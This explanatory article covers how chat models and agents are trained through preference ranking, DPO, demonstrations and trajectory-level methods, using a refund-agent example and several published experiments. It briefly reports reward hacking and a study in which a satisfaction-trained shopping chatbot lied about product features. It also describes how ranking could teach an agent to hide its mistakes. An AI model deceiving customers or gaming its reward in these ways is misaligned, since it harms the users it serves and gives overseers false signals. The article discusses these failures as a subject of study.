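# Preference ranking and demonstrations as ways to train AI agents

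## How chat models and agents are trained

Preference ranking and demonstration are two ways to teach an AI model how to behave. In preference ranking, a judge compares two or more outputs and says which is better, without scoring or correcting them. In demonstration, a person or a stronger model does the task, and the model being trained learns from a record of what they did. Ranking did much to shape the chat models that became popular from late 2022. Developers have since turned the same kind of language model into agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs or issuing payments. Each action can change the situation the model faces next. Researchers disagree about how well rankings can teach a model to do such tasks, and whether demonstrations or automatic checks of the result work better.

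### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model begins with pretraining. Developers take a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it gives a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Beam, an open-weight model described in the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens.

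Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook whose online edition is called the RLHF Book, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B gave the right name, then continued with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

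This further work is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token training as before to a much smaller collection of prompts paired with good answers. Each answer is in effect a demonstration, and training moves the model towards that particular text, token by token. Preference training, as Lambert points out, works on the response as a whole. It teaches the model which of two responses is better, and so also what to avoid.

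### The three stages of RLHF

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a number that rates what it did, and is adjusted to make highly rated behaviour more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number comes from a second model trained to predict human rankings. Researchers first used the idea on simulated robots and Atari games. A team at OpenAI (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) developed the version that became standard for chat models and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from the base model GPT-3, hired about 40 contractors as labellers, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

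The first stage of training InstructGPT was supervised fine-tuning. Labellers wrote the answers they wanted to see for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on those answers.

For the second stage, the team collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts. A labeller ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The team then trained a reward model on these comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

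The third stage needed no labellers. The fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the model towards answers with higher scores. Each episode was one prompt and one answer.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the models had not merely adapted to the tastes of the people who ranked them. The signal was noisy, since any two of the training labellers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

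### Turning rankings into scores

A ranking contains no numbers, and reinforcement learning needs one. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a judge preferring output A to output B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

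The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the probability that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Developers train the reward model to give scores that make the judge's choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising −log σ(r(A) − r(B)) over all the pairs, where A is the output the judge chose. If two outputs score 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the judge chose the higher-scoring output and 1.31 when the judge chose the lower-scoring one. The larger loss leads to a larger correction to the reward model.

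The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A ranking therefore doesn't show whether either output is good enough. A judge can rank two botched attempts as easily as two excellent ones. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

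In the third stage the simplest goal would be the highest possible score. Developers instead maximise the score minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's reply, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model at the start of this stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In this case it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the replies that π now gives. A reply that has become ten times as probable as at the start contributes a value of about 2.3 to that average. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

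The penalty is needed because the reward model only estimates what people like. Its scores are accurate for replies similar to those it was trained on, and become less reliable as the policy moves further from them. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce replies that score highly but have little merit. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. Ouyang and colleagues found that the method also made the model worse at some standard language tests, and they greatly reduced this loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the third stage.

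### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF in this form is cumbersome, since it involves several models and a reinforcement learning loop in which the policy must keep producing fresh replies. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the ranked pairs directly. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. The penalised objective above has an exact solution. The best policy takes the starting probability of each reply, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

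π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling term. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But solving the equation for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The troublesome term now depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a pair in which A won:

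L = −log σ( β log(π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)) )

Training measures how much more probable the preferred reply has become since the start, does the same for the rejected reply, and widens the gap between the two. Both ratios start at 1, so the gap is zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred reply and halving that of the rejected one makes the gap 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. This corresponds to a predicted preference of only 53%, so there is still a strong training signal to widen the gap. Updates are weighted to be largest for pairs that the model orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

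In the DPO paper's experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering in single-turn dialogue. Each task calls for a single reply. DPO learns from the same ranked pairs as RLHF and makes the same assumption about how judges choose between replies, so both lack any information the rankings leave out.

### What an agent adds

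Suppose a shop charges a customer twice for one order, and the customer complains. An agent with access to the shop's payment system has to open the account, find both charges, confirm that they are duplicates, refund one of them and write to the customer. In one run, the agent does all of this correctly. In another, it completes the earlier steps but refunds a charge for a different order. Both runs end with the same polite message apologising and promising the money within a few days.

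The *policy* is the model that chooses the actions. It gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text it has received so far, including whatever the payment system has returned. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, with its observations, actions and result, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in it, here five. Lambert writes the probability of a trajectory as a product, with one factor for each of the policy's actions and one for each of the environment's responses. Training can change only the policy's factors. In standard RLHF the horizon is 1. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) bases its survey of agent training on the contrast between this and multi-step tasks.

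A *demonstration* of this task would be the recorded trajectory of an experienced clerk, or a stronger model, making the refund. The simplest way to use this record is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's next action at each point.

An *outcome reward* is a score for the final result. For example, a short program could inspect the account afterwards and return 1 if the agent has refunded one of the duplicate charges and nothing else, and 0 otherwise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such rewards as easy to produce wherever an automatic check exists, but sparse. The faulty refund run gets a 0, which doesn't identify the fourth step as the mistake. Working out which steps caused a success or a failure is called the credit assignment problem.

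A *process reward* is a score for a single step. The faulty run would get full marks for each of its first three steps but not for the fourth. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems by training reward models on each and having every reward model choose the best of 500 candidate solutions. The models trained on step-level feedback chose better at every amount of training data. Having people score individual steps is slow and expensive, so developers often train a process reward model to do it instead. *VeriGate* (2026) cautions that such a model can be biased and open to reward hacking, whereas a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to cheat. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes avoiding the expense by rewarding a model only for correctly predicting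 whether an attempt succeeded, on the reasoning that good predictions will require it to examine the steps.

The last term, *distribution shift*, is the difference between the situations a model trained on and those its own actions lead it into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) observe in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner's actions affect its later inputs. For example, if every demonstration shows a correct refund, a policy that refunds the wrong charge even once faces a situation it has had no practice with, in which the customer has been refunded for the wrong charge and both duplicates remain on the account.

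Developers now combine several of these signals in one model. To build Beam, Reflection first trained an "agentic expert" with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning, which ran for four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks. It trained a separate expert for alignment. It then merged the two through on-policy distillation, in which a student model produces its own outputs and learns to match the experts on them. Lambert describes similar recipes at Xiaomi and NVIDIA, though laboratories are far from agreeing on them.

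### Two separate choices

Designers of such training must choose both the kind of signal to collect (a ranking, a demonstration or a score) and what it covers (one reply, one step or a whole run). Arguments about agents often conflate these choices. In the refund example, a ranking can compare either the closing messages or the full trajectories. The closing messages are identical, so a judge who sees only those has no reason to prefer either run. A reward model given the same complaint and message for both runs must also score them equally, which under Bradley–Terry means each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A judge who sees the full trajectories will easily prefer the correct run.

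The data and the reward model also need not use the same unit. According to *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a developer can train a model to rate single steps from data that rates only complete trajectories. Similarly, in behaviour cloning, people record a whole run and the model trains on it one action at a time. The table below classifies the methods by what people or programs supply.

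| Kind of signal | About one reply | About one step | About a whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | RLHF and DPO for chat models | RLHF or DPO on alternative next actions | RLHF or DPO on pairs of trajectories |
| Demonstration | Supervised fine-tuning on written answers | An expert's choice of action in a situation the learner has reached | Behaviour cloning on recorded trajectories |
| Score or test | Automatic check of a single answer | Process reward | Outcome reward |

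## The case that ranking replies does not teach a model to act

Critics of preference training argue that it prepares a model for a different problem from the one an agent faces. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) takes it as given that standard RLHF and DPO fail on multi-step tasks. Roitman's reasons include that it is difficult to trace a failure to one step and that an agent needs to discover new ways of using its tools.

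### Preference training as a one-step problem

Zhang and colleagues state the criticism formally in their survey. They describe both kinds of training as Markov decision processes, a standard way to model a decision-maker in a changing situation. Each process has states, actions, rewards, and probabilities that a given action will lead from one state to another. The objective is to collect as much reward as possible.

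| | Preference training | Agent training | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The whole situation at each step, which the agent sees only in part | Everything in the payment system, of which the agent sees the records it opens |
| Action | A text | A text, or an operation such as a tool call | Writing to the customer, or refunding a charge |
| Transition | The episode ends | The environment moves to a new state, partly by chance | The account balance changes, or the customer writes back |
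| Reward | One score for the reply | A score on completion, sometimes with smaller ones for progress | 1 if the agent refunded one duplicate charge and nothing else |
| Objective | Highest average score per reply | Highest average total over the run | A correct account at the end |

For an agent, the quantity to maximise is:

average of [ R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s is the state, a the action and R the reward at each step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward for the fifth action counts for 96% of its value, and a reward for the hundredth counts for 37%.

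When an agent has only partial information, a reasonable decision can also have a bad result. The agent might refund one of the duplicate charges after the bank has already reversed it, because the payment system doesn't show the reversal yet. Chenchen Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, that most current methods judge actions by their results and so don't distinguish poor decisions from missing information.

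With a horizon of 1, the sum above has a single term and becomes the objective of preference training. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats a single exchange as a special case of a longer interaction. Critics need further arguments to show that what a model learns from single exchanges fails to carry over to longer interactions, and four such arguments recur in the literature.

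### The judge sees the reply and not its effects

People usually rank replies before anyone has acted on them, so they have to predict how useful each reply will be. The reply itself can distort that prediction. Training on such rankings therefore rewards a model for replies that seem useful, whether or not they turn out to be.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, which the customer could learn only by asking. A language model played the customer and ranked the conversations, in one version as soon as they ended and in the other after learning whether the product it had chosen met its requirement. The team scored the real benefit to the customer as −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one. When the customer ranked conversations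 as soon as they ended, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. In one case the chatbot falsely told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one.

The team then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Satisfaction right after the conversation was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate rankings and 3.69 for the other. Once buyers learned what they had bought, the ratings were 2.65 for the first chatbot and 3.71 for the second. The average benefit was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%.

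Suppose that in a third run of the refund task, the agent refunds the wrong charge, notices, and tells the customer that fixing the mistake will take another day. A judge who reads only the closing messages may well prefer the cheerful message from the faulty run to this honest one, and training on that ranking would make the agent less likely to admit such mistakes.

The experiment supports the critics' premise about timing. But both chatbots in the human study learned from ranked pairs through DPO, and giving the judge information about the outcome removed most of the harm while still using rankings as the training signal.

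### One verdict covers many steps

Even if the judge sees everything, the credit assignment problem remains, because judging one run better than another does not show which actions made it better. Training that applies the verdict equally to every action in a run will discourage good actions in failed runs and encourage bad ones in successful runs.

The problem grows with the length of the task. Chenchen Zhang puts a typical reply in early RLHF at about 500 tokens. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. In an attempt that long, one wrong tool call at the third turn can lead training to penalize dozens of later, correct actions just as much. *CIGPO* (2026), which proposes a method for agents that read evidence over several turns, says DPO has no built-in way to handle this.

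Ranking works better in the refund example than the general argument implies. If a developer applies DPO to the two complete runs, the loss compares the sums of the log-probability ratios of their actions. The runs are identical for the first three steps, so those terms cancel, and training acts only on the refund and the message that follows it. Two independent attempts will rarely match this closely. If the failed run had found the charges through a quicker search, training would have made that search less probable.

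Rewarding results instead of ranking them has the same problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training agents, has the model attempt a task several times and compares each score with the group's average. If one of four refund attempts succeeds, the average is 0.25. Every action in the successful attempt then gets a credit of 0.75, and every action in the failed ones gets −0.25, including the correct lookups. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this uniform credit as a limitation of GRPO, and notes that other methods already train agents on preferences between trajectories. *RTPO* (2026) warns that applying one number to every turn can make training diverge or the policy collapse.

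Later theoretical work by some of DPO's inventors found that a model trained with it implicitly learns a value for each token, which would give finer credit than the single verdict seems to allow. But Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regressing the Relative Future* that the derivation assumes deterministic transitions, meaning that each action has only one possible consequence. That assumption holds when a model is adding tokens to its own reply, but not when a customer might answer in any number of ways.

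### The training histories belong to other policies

When developers use ranked replies from a longer conversation, they commonly treat everything before the last reply as a fixed prompt and train the model only on that reply. Rafailov and colleagues applied DPO to a set of multi-turn dialogues this way. The earlier replies in such data come from whichever model or person took part in the original conversation, whereas in use the model continues from its own earlier replies.

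Li and colleagues distinguish static tests, in which a model responds to a stored history, from interactive tasks, in which the model's replies affect what happens next. For example, a clarifying question may reveal a missing requirement, or a suggested repair may produce a new error message. A model can therefore do well on every stored history and still do badly in conversations it has helped to create. Ross and colleagues described this distribution shift for learners that imitate an expert.

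Collecting more rankings of the same kind would not help. If every refund in the stored conversations is correct, ranking more of the closing messages will not teach the model to notice or reverse a mistaken refund.

### Good replies need not make a good plan

Choosing the most attractive reply at each turn may not lead to the best final result. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give the example of a user who wants help with an article. A model might draft a pleasing introduction when asked for one, and later a pleasing conclusion that does not fit with it. A question about tone would have been a less impressive reply but more useful for the article.

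In the refund task, the customer would most like to read immediately that the money is coming. The useful first action is to open the account, which gives the customer nothing to read. A judge comparing the two as next moves may prefer the promise, which would commit the shop to a refund before the agent has confirmed that the charges are duplicates.

To correct for this, Wu and colleagues had a language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. They scored each conversation on task success, length and how engaging it was. They then ranked the candidates by score and trained on the ranked pairs with DPO, among other methods. In document editing, rewards that looked one, two or three turns ahead worked better than immediate rewards. One of the immediate rewards used the same measures without the look-ahead, so the look-ahead is the likely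 cause. In a study with 201 people, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%. The gains on harder tasks were modest in absolute terms. The best version passed 14% of coding tasks, compared with 11% for a model that was only prompted to ask questions.

The strength of this argument depends on what the judges rank. If they could rank possible next actions by the final result each would lead to, assuming the best choices afterwards, then always taking the top-ranked action would produce the best plan. But people comparing two possible next replies seldom know what final result each would lead to.

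### The REFUEL experiment

Gao and colleagues designed a method, REFUEL, that addresses both the borrowed histories and the short-sighted choices. It works in rounds:

1. The current model holds a conversation with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. From that point it writes two alternative replies, and continues the conversation to the end after each.
3. A reward model scores the two finished conversations.
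4. Training adjusts the policy so that the change in the two replies' relative probability matches the difference in final scores.

One pair of scores is noisy, because chance events later in the conversation affect them. On average, though, the difference equals the difference in the final score that the current model can expect after each reply. REFUEL estimates this by regression, minimising the squared error:

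( (1/η) · [ log(π(y|s) / πₜ(y|s)) − log(π(y′|s) / πₜ(y′|s)) ] − [ r(end) − r(end′) ] )²

Here s is the conversation so far, y and y′ are the two replies, πₜ is the current policy and π is the new one. The last bracket contains the scores of the finished conversations, and η controls the size of the update. If the scores are 2 and 1 and η is 0.5, the error is zero when the ratio of the first reply's probability to the second's is about 1.65 times what it was under πₜ. The rescaling term that caused problems for DPO cancels here too, because both replies follow the same conversation.

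The experiment started from the chat model Llama 3 8B, with the larger Llama 3.1 70B playing the user. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with those of the starting model on 500 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. All four versions use the same kind of regression, so they differ mainly in where the earlier turns came from and which turns were used for training.

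| Earlier turns | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | Last only | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Stored conversations | Any turn | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| The model's own conversations | Last only | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| The model's own conversations | Any turn (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

The simplest form of DPO, trained on the last turn of stored conversations, gave the best first replies, but by turn 5 it did worse than the starting model, winning 46.8% of comparisons. Each change helped on average, and together they helped most. With 500 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the small gap between the last two rows at turn 5 could be due to chance, but the ten-point gap between the first and last rows is unlikely to be.

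REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model also had a higher win rate than Llama 3.1 70B at turns four and five, though the larger model had a higher average over the whole conversation, at 61.2%. In a second test, the user's questions came from existing dialogues and stayed the same whatever the model replied. REFUEL still won 79.6% of comparisons on one dataset, against 73.4% for the next best method. So the model's own earlier replies seem to matter even when they don't influence the user.

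Gao and colleagues also proved a bound on how far REFUEL can fall short of a better policy. The bound tightens with more rounds of training and more accurate regression, and loosens in proportion to the number of turns. It is weak when the better policy depends on situations or replies that the model rarely produces. For example, a model that almost never tries to reverse a mistaken refund would have little chance to learn the value of doing so.

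These conversations had at most five turns and no tools, and language models played both user and judge. The method would also be harder to apply to agents. A developer can return to an earlier point in a conversation just by feeding the text back to the model, but trying two refunds from the same starting point requires a test copy of the payment system that can be restored to its earlier state.

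### Horizon and ranking

Zhang and colleagues call their one-step category "preference-based", but it includes models trained without any ranking, using a rule-based check of a single answer, such as a comparison with the known solution to a mathematics problem. Ranking can also be used in many-step training, where a judge ranks two whole trajectories. The contrast Zhang and colleagues draw is therefore between short and long horizons, and a developer who replaced rankings with automatic checks of single replies would still be training over a short horizon.

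Successful agent training is limited evidence against ranking. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small instruction-tuned model on text adventure games with two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution. Its success rate rose from 17% to 88%. In games with four times as many rooms and objects, training raised the rate from 3% to 51%. The original model had clearly not learned to act well in these games, and practice on whole games taught it much of what it lacked. But the comparison was with the original model, so it doesn't show whether ranking whole games would have worked as well.

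## The case for ranking whole trajectories and single steps

Defenders of ranking can accept most of these criticisms but reply that they concern the unit being ranked, and that judges should compare stretches of behaviour, finished runs or well-chosen single actions. The history of RLHF supports this view. Five years before InstructGPT, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human rankings to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, tasks where every action affects the next situation.

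### Ranking clips of robots and games

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write a reward function for, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and an unhuman body. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted in the simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more predicted reward.
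2. The system picked pairs of clips from the recordings, each one or two seconds long. A person said which was better, or that they were equally good or impossible to compare.
3. Supervised training fitted a reward model to all the comparisons so far.

The reward model gives a score r to every moment, and the score of a clip is the sum over its moments:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ( Σ r in clip 1 − Σ r in clip 2 )

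People judge whole clips, while the policy receives a reward at every step. If the preferred clips usually show an upright robot, a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons gives upright moments a higher score. This method assigns credit statistically and needs many varied comparisons.

Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons came close to those trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score. Random exploration rarely gets a car past its rivals, and the labellers gave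 credit for any progress towards overtaking. The team also taught a simulated hopping robot to do repeated backflips, using 900 comparisons they made themselves in under an hour.

In their further tests, judges who compared single frames of the robots instead of clips would have needed far more comparisons to produce the same results. When judges made all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Judges had to keep ranking new behaviour as the policy changed, for the same reason that stored conversations make poor training material for a chat model.

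A person can see within a second or two whether a robot is falling over, but the first few steps of processing a refund may give little indication of how it will end.

### Marking progress within an episode

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined clip rankings with expert demonstrations, so the policy started from imitation and then improved on it. DeepMind later applied a similar combination to agents that follow spoken-style instructions in a simulated 3D playhouse (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

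The team began with behaviour cloning on recordings of two people, one setting tasks or asking questions and the other responding. People then gave the cloned agent instructions in five-minute episodes. Comparing two episodes would have been difficult, because each had its own room, dialogue and tasks, and even episodes that start the same way soon diverge. So raters watched one episode at a time and marked moments when the agent made or lost progress. When the agent was told to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, for example, it got a positive mark for picking up the roll and a negative one for dropping it on the floor. Raters made about 14 marks per episode and 5.1 million in all.

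The team treated each mark as a ranking of two moments. A positive mark means that the rater prefers the situation after it to the situation before it, and a negative mark means the reverse. A reward model learned a utility U for the episode up to any time t, using the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of moments. The agent's reward at each step was the change in utility:

reward at step t = U(up to t + 1) − U(up to t)

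These rewards add up to the change in utility over the whole episode, so dropping the roll and picking it up again earns nothing extra.

The final agent trained on this reward while continuing to imitate people. In live sessions, people judged 89% of its interactions successful, which was 93% of the rate for humans in the same role. It did better than the agent trained by cloning alone and, in a test on fixed scenarios, better than a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters. Agents trained on programmed rewards for six scripted tasks did well on those tasks but poorly when people gave them instructions in their own words, which also supports the case for human judgement.

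The method depends on raters recognising progress. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent may learn to avoid a step that raters often mark as a setback, even when the goal can't be reached without it. The agent also improved more at movement than at answering questions. During most of the reinforcement learning, the system replayed the human's recorded instructions, so the agent couldn't learn to ask a clarifying question and use the answer.

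Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, returned to ranking complete runs. In their task, from the video game Bleeding Edge, players take about ten seconds to run across an island to one of three jump pads. The team wanted an agent that always chose the same pad. Following the recipe for chat models, they first trained it to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, then 300 selected successful runs. The agent then reached a pad in 89% of attempts, with no strong favourite. Next, they trained a reward model on ranked trajectories to score each new attempt as a whole. With only about 100 comparisons, it predicted the order of unseen pairs more than 90% of the time. The rankings came from a rule that placed the desired pad above the others and fast runs above slow ones, so they had none of the noise of human judgement.

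Training towards the left pad succeeded, but training towards the right pad reached a success rate of only about 40% after a day of play. The imitation stage caused the problem. Only 1% of the runs that reached the right pad began from the starting points on the right-hand side, so from there the agent almost never did what would have earned a high score. The team fixed this by first imitating the top-scoring 20% of the agent's own runs. A ranking can make a behaviour more common only if the policy sometimes produces it or someone adds an example of it to the data.

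### Comparing finished conversations

Parts of a conversation can be hard to rank on their own. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) give the example of a seller whose very high opening price looks like a mistake but may lead to a better sale. They therefore ask a judge to compare two finished conversations that began from the same prompt.

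They also drop the assumption that every conversation has a hidden score. Suppose a judge prefers lesson A to B, B to C and C to A, each time with probability two-thirds. No three scores can produce this pattern under Bradley–Terry. A policy can still be hard to beat, and Lang and colleagues look for the one with the best result against its strongest rival:

π* = the policy π that maximises the lowest value, over all rivals π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

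This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in game theory where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the example, the solution is to give each lesson a third of the time. The judge would then prefer any rival's lesson exactly half the time. The full objective also penalises moving away from a starting policy, as RLHF does.

Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), improves a policy by training it against itself. The value of a reply mid-conversation is the probability that the finished conversation will be preferred to a fresh one by the current policy, minus the later penalties. The fresh conversation starts from the original prompt, so even a clever reply gets a low value if the conversation has already gone badly. Each update raises the probability of replies with high values. Lang and colleagues proved that MTPO converges to the equilibrium when the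 situations are few enough to list in a table. The version for language models uses approximations.

In the main experiment, one language model taught a topic to another, which played a student with particular learning habits. Google's Gemini Ultra judged the lessons. The single-turn baseline used Gemini's rankings of two possible next replies, made with instructions to consider the effect on the whole conversation. With teachers of 770 million parameters, RLHF on finished lessons won 55% of comparisons against this baseline, and the better variant of MTPO won 72%. With 3 billion parameters, RLHF won 82% and MTPO won over 90%.

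For a second baseline, the team played out the conversation after each of the two replies and had a judge rank the finished versions. With the smaller judge model used for this test, the resulting policy was no better than one trained on the judge's guesses about the future, winning 48.5% of comparisons. MTPO's better variant beat it 63% of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest that a reply's value goes out of date when the policy continuing the conversation changes. REFUEL avoids this by playing out new conversations in every round.

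Another experiment tested how much information ranking loses. A model playing a car dealer tried to sell at a high price. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 when trained only on which of two conversations was better. The comparisons came from the prices, so this tested ranking with a very reliable judge.

### Direct preference optimisation for trajectories

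DPO can also train on pairs of trajectories, by treating a whole run as one long reply. If P stands for the environment's factors, the probability of a run τ is:

p(τ) = P(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …

Putting this in place of the probability of a reply in DPO's formula gives the reward of a run at task q:

R(τ) = β log( p(τ) / p₀(τ) ) + β log Z(q)

where p₀ is the probability under the starting policy. Both policies act in the same environment, so every factor P appears once above the line and once below it. These factors cancel, even if nobody knows their values. What remains is:

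R(τ) = β · Σ log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π₀(aₜ|sₜ) ) + β log Z(q)

As in ordinary DPO, Z(q) cancels between two attempts at the same task from the same start. The loss for a pair in which run A won is therefore:

L = −log σ( β · Σ over A of log(π/π₀) − β · Σ over B of log(π/π₀) )

The training code only has to leave the environment's tokens out of the loss. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) start from this loss in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, but object that it gives every action the same supervision.

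The derivation has a weak point when chance plays a part. DPO's formula makes successful runs more probable by a fixed factor, but a policy controls only its own actions. If a refund succeeded because the customer happened to supply an order number, the formula would require customers to do so more often. For the best policy that an agent can actually follow, the sum in the loss equals:

β · Σ log(π/π₀) = R(τ) − V(s₀) − luck

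V(s₀) is the value of the starting situation, which is the expected result minus the penalty for moving away from π₀. It cancels between two runs with the same start. Luck is how much better than expected the environment's responses turned out in total, and it doesn't cancel. When each action has only one possible consequence, luck is zero and the derivation is exact. Otherwise, training gives the agent's actions some of the credit for the customer's helpfulness.

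A different difficulty appears if the penalty applies to single steps. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) replaces the probability of a run with a measure of how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Every step then brings its own copy of log Z. A five-step run has five copies and an eight-step run has eight, so they no longer cancel. The method, DMPO, divides each run's total by its length, adjusted for discounting. The environment's factors cancel as before, and the log-ratio of the action at step t in a run of T steps gets the weight:

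φ(t, T) = γᵗ · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

If γ is close to 1, the weights in a five-step run are about 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Early actions get more weight because they influence every later situation. But in the refund task, the costly mistake is the fourth action, which gets a weight of only 0.4.

*SDPO* (2025), a study of agents in social conversations, argues that DMPO applies the discount twice by mistake. It proposes training on segments of equal length from the two conversations, taken around the turn where the worse one went wrong. The copies of log Z then cancel without any division, and the training ignores turns unrelated to the error.

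### From whole runs to single steps

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested the trajectory loss on language-model agents in *Trial and Error*. Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), first trains an agent to imitate successful expert runs. The agent then attempts the same tasks, and ETO pairs each failure with the expert's success for DPO training. The team used a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters on three benchmarks: shopping on a simulated website, elementary science experiments and household chores, the last two described in text. Expert runs averaged between five and 14 turns.

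ETO raised the average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 out of 100 in the shopping task, from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar variations of the science tasks, and from 67.2 to 72.4 on unfamiliar household tasks. Adding only the agent's own successes to the cloning data gave 63.6, 54.3 and 66.4. So the agent gained more from comparing successful runs with failed ones than from additional successful examples.

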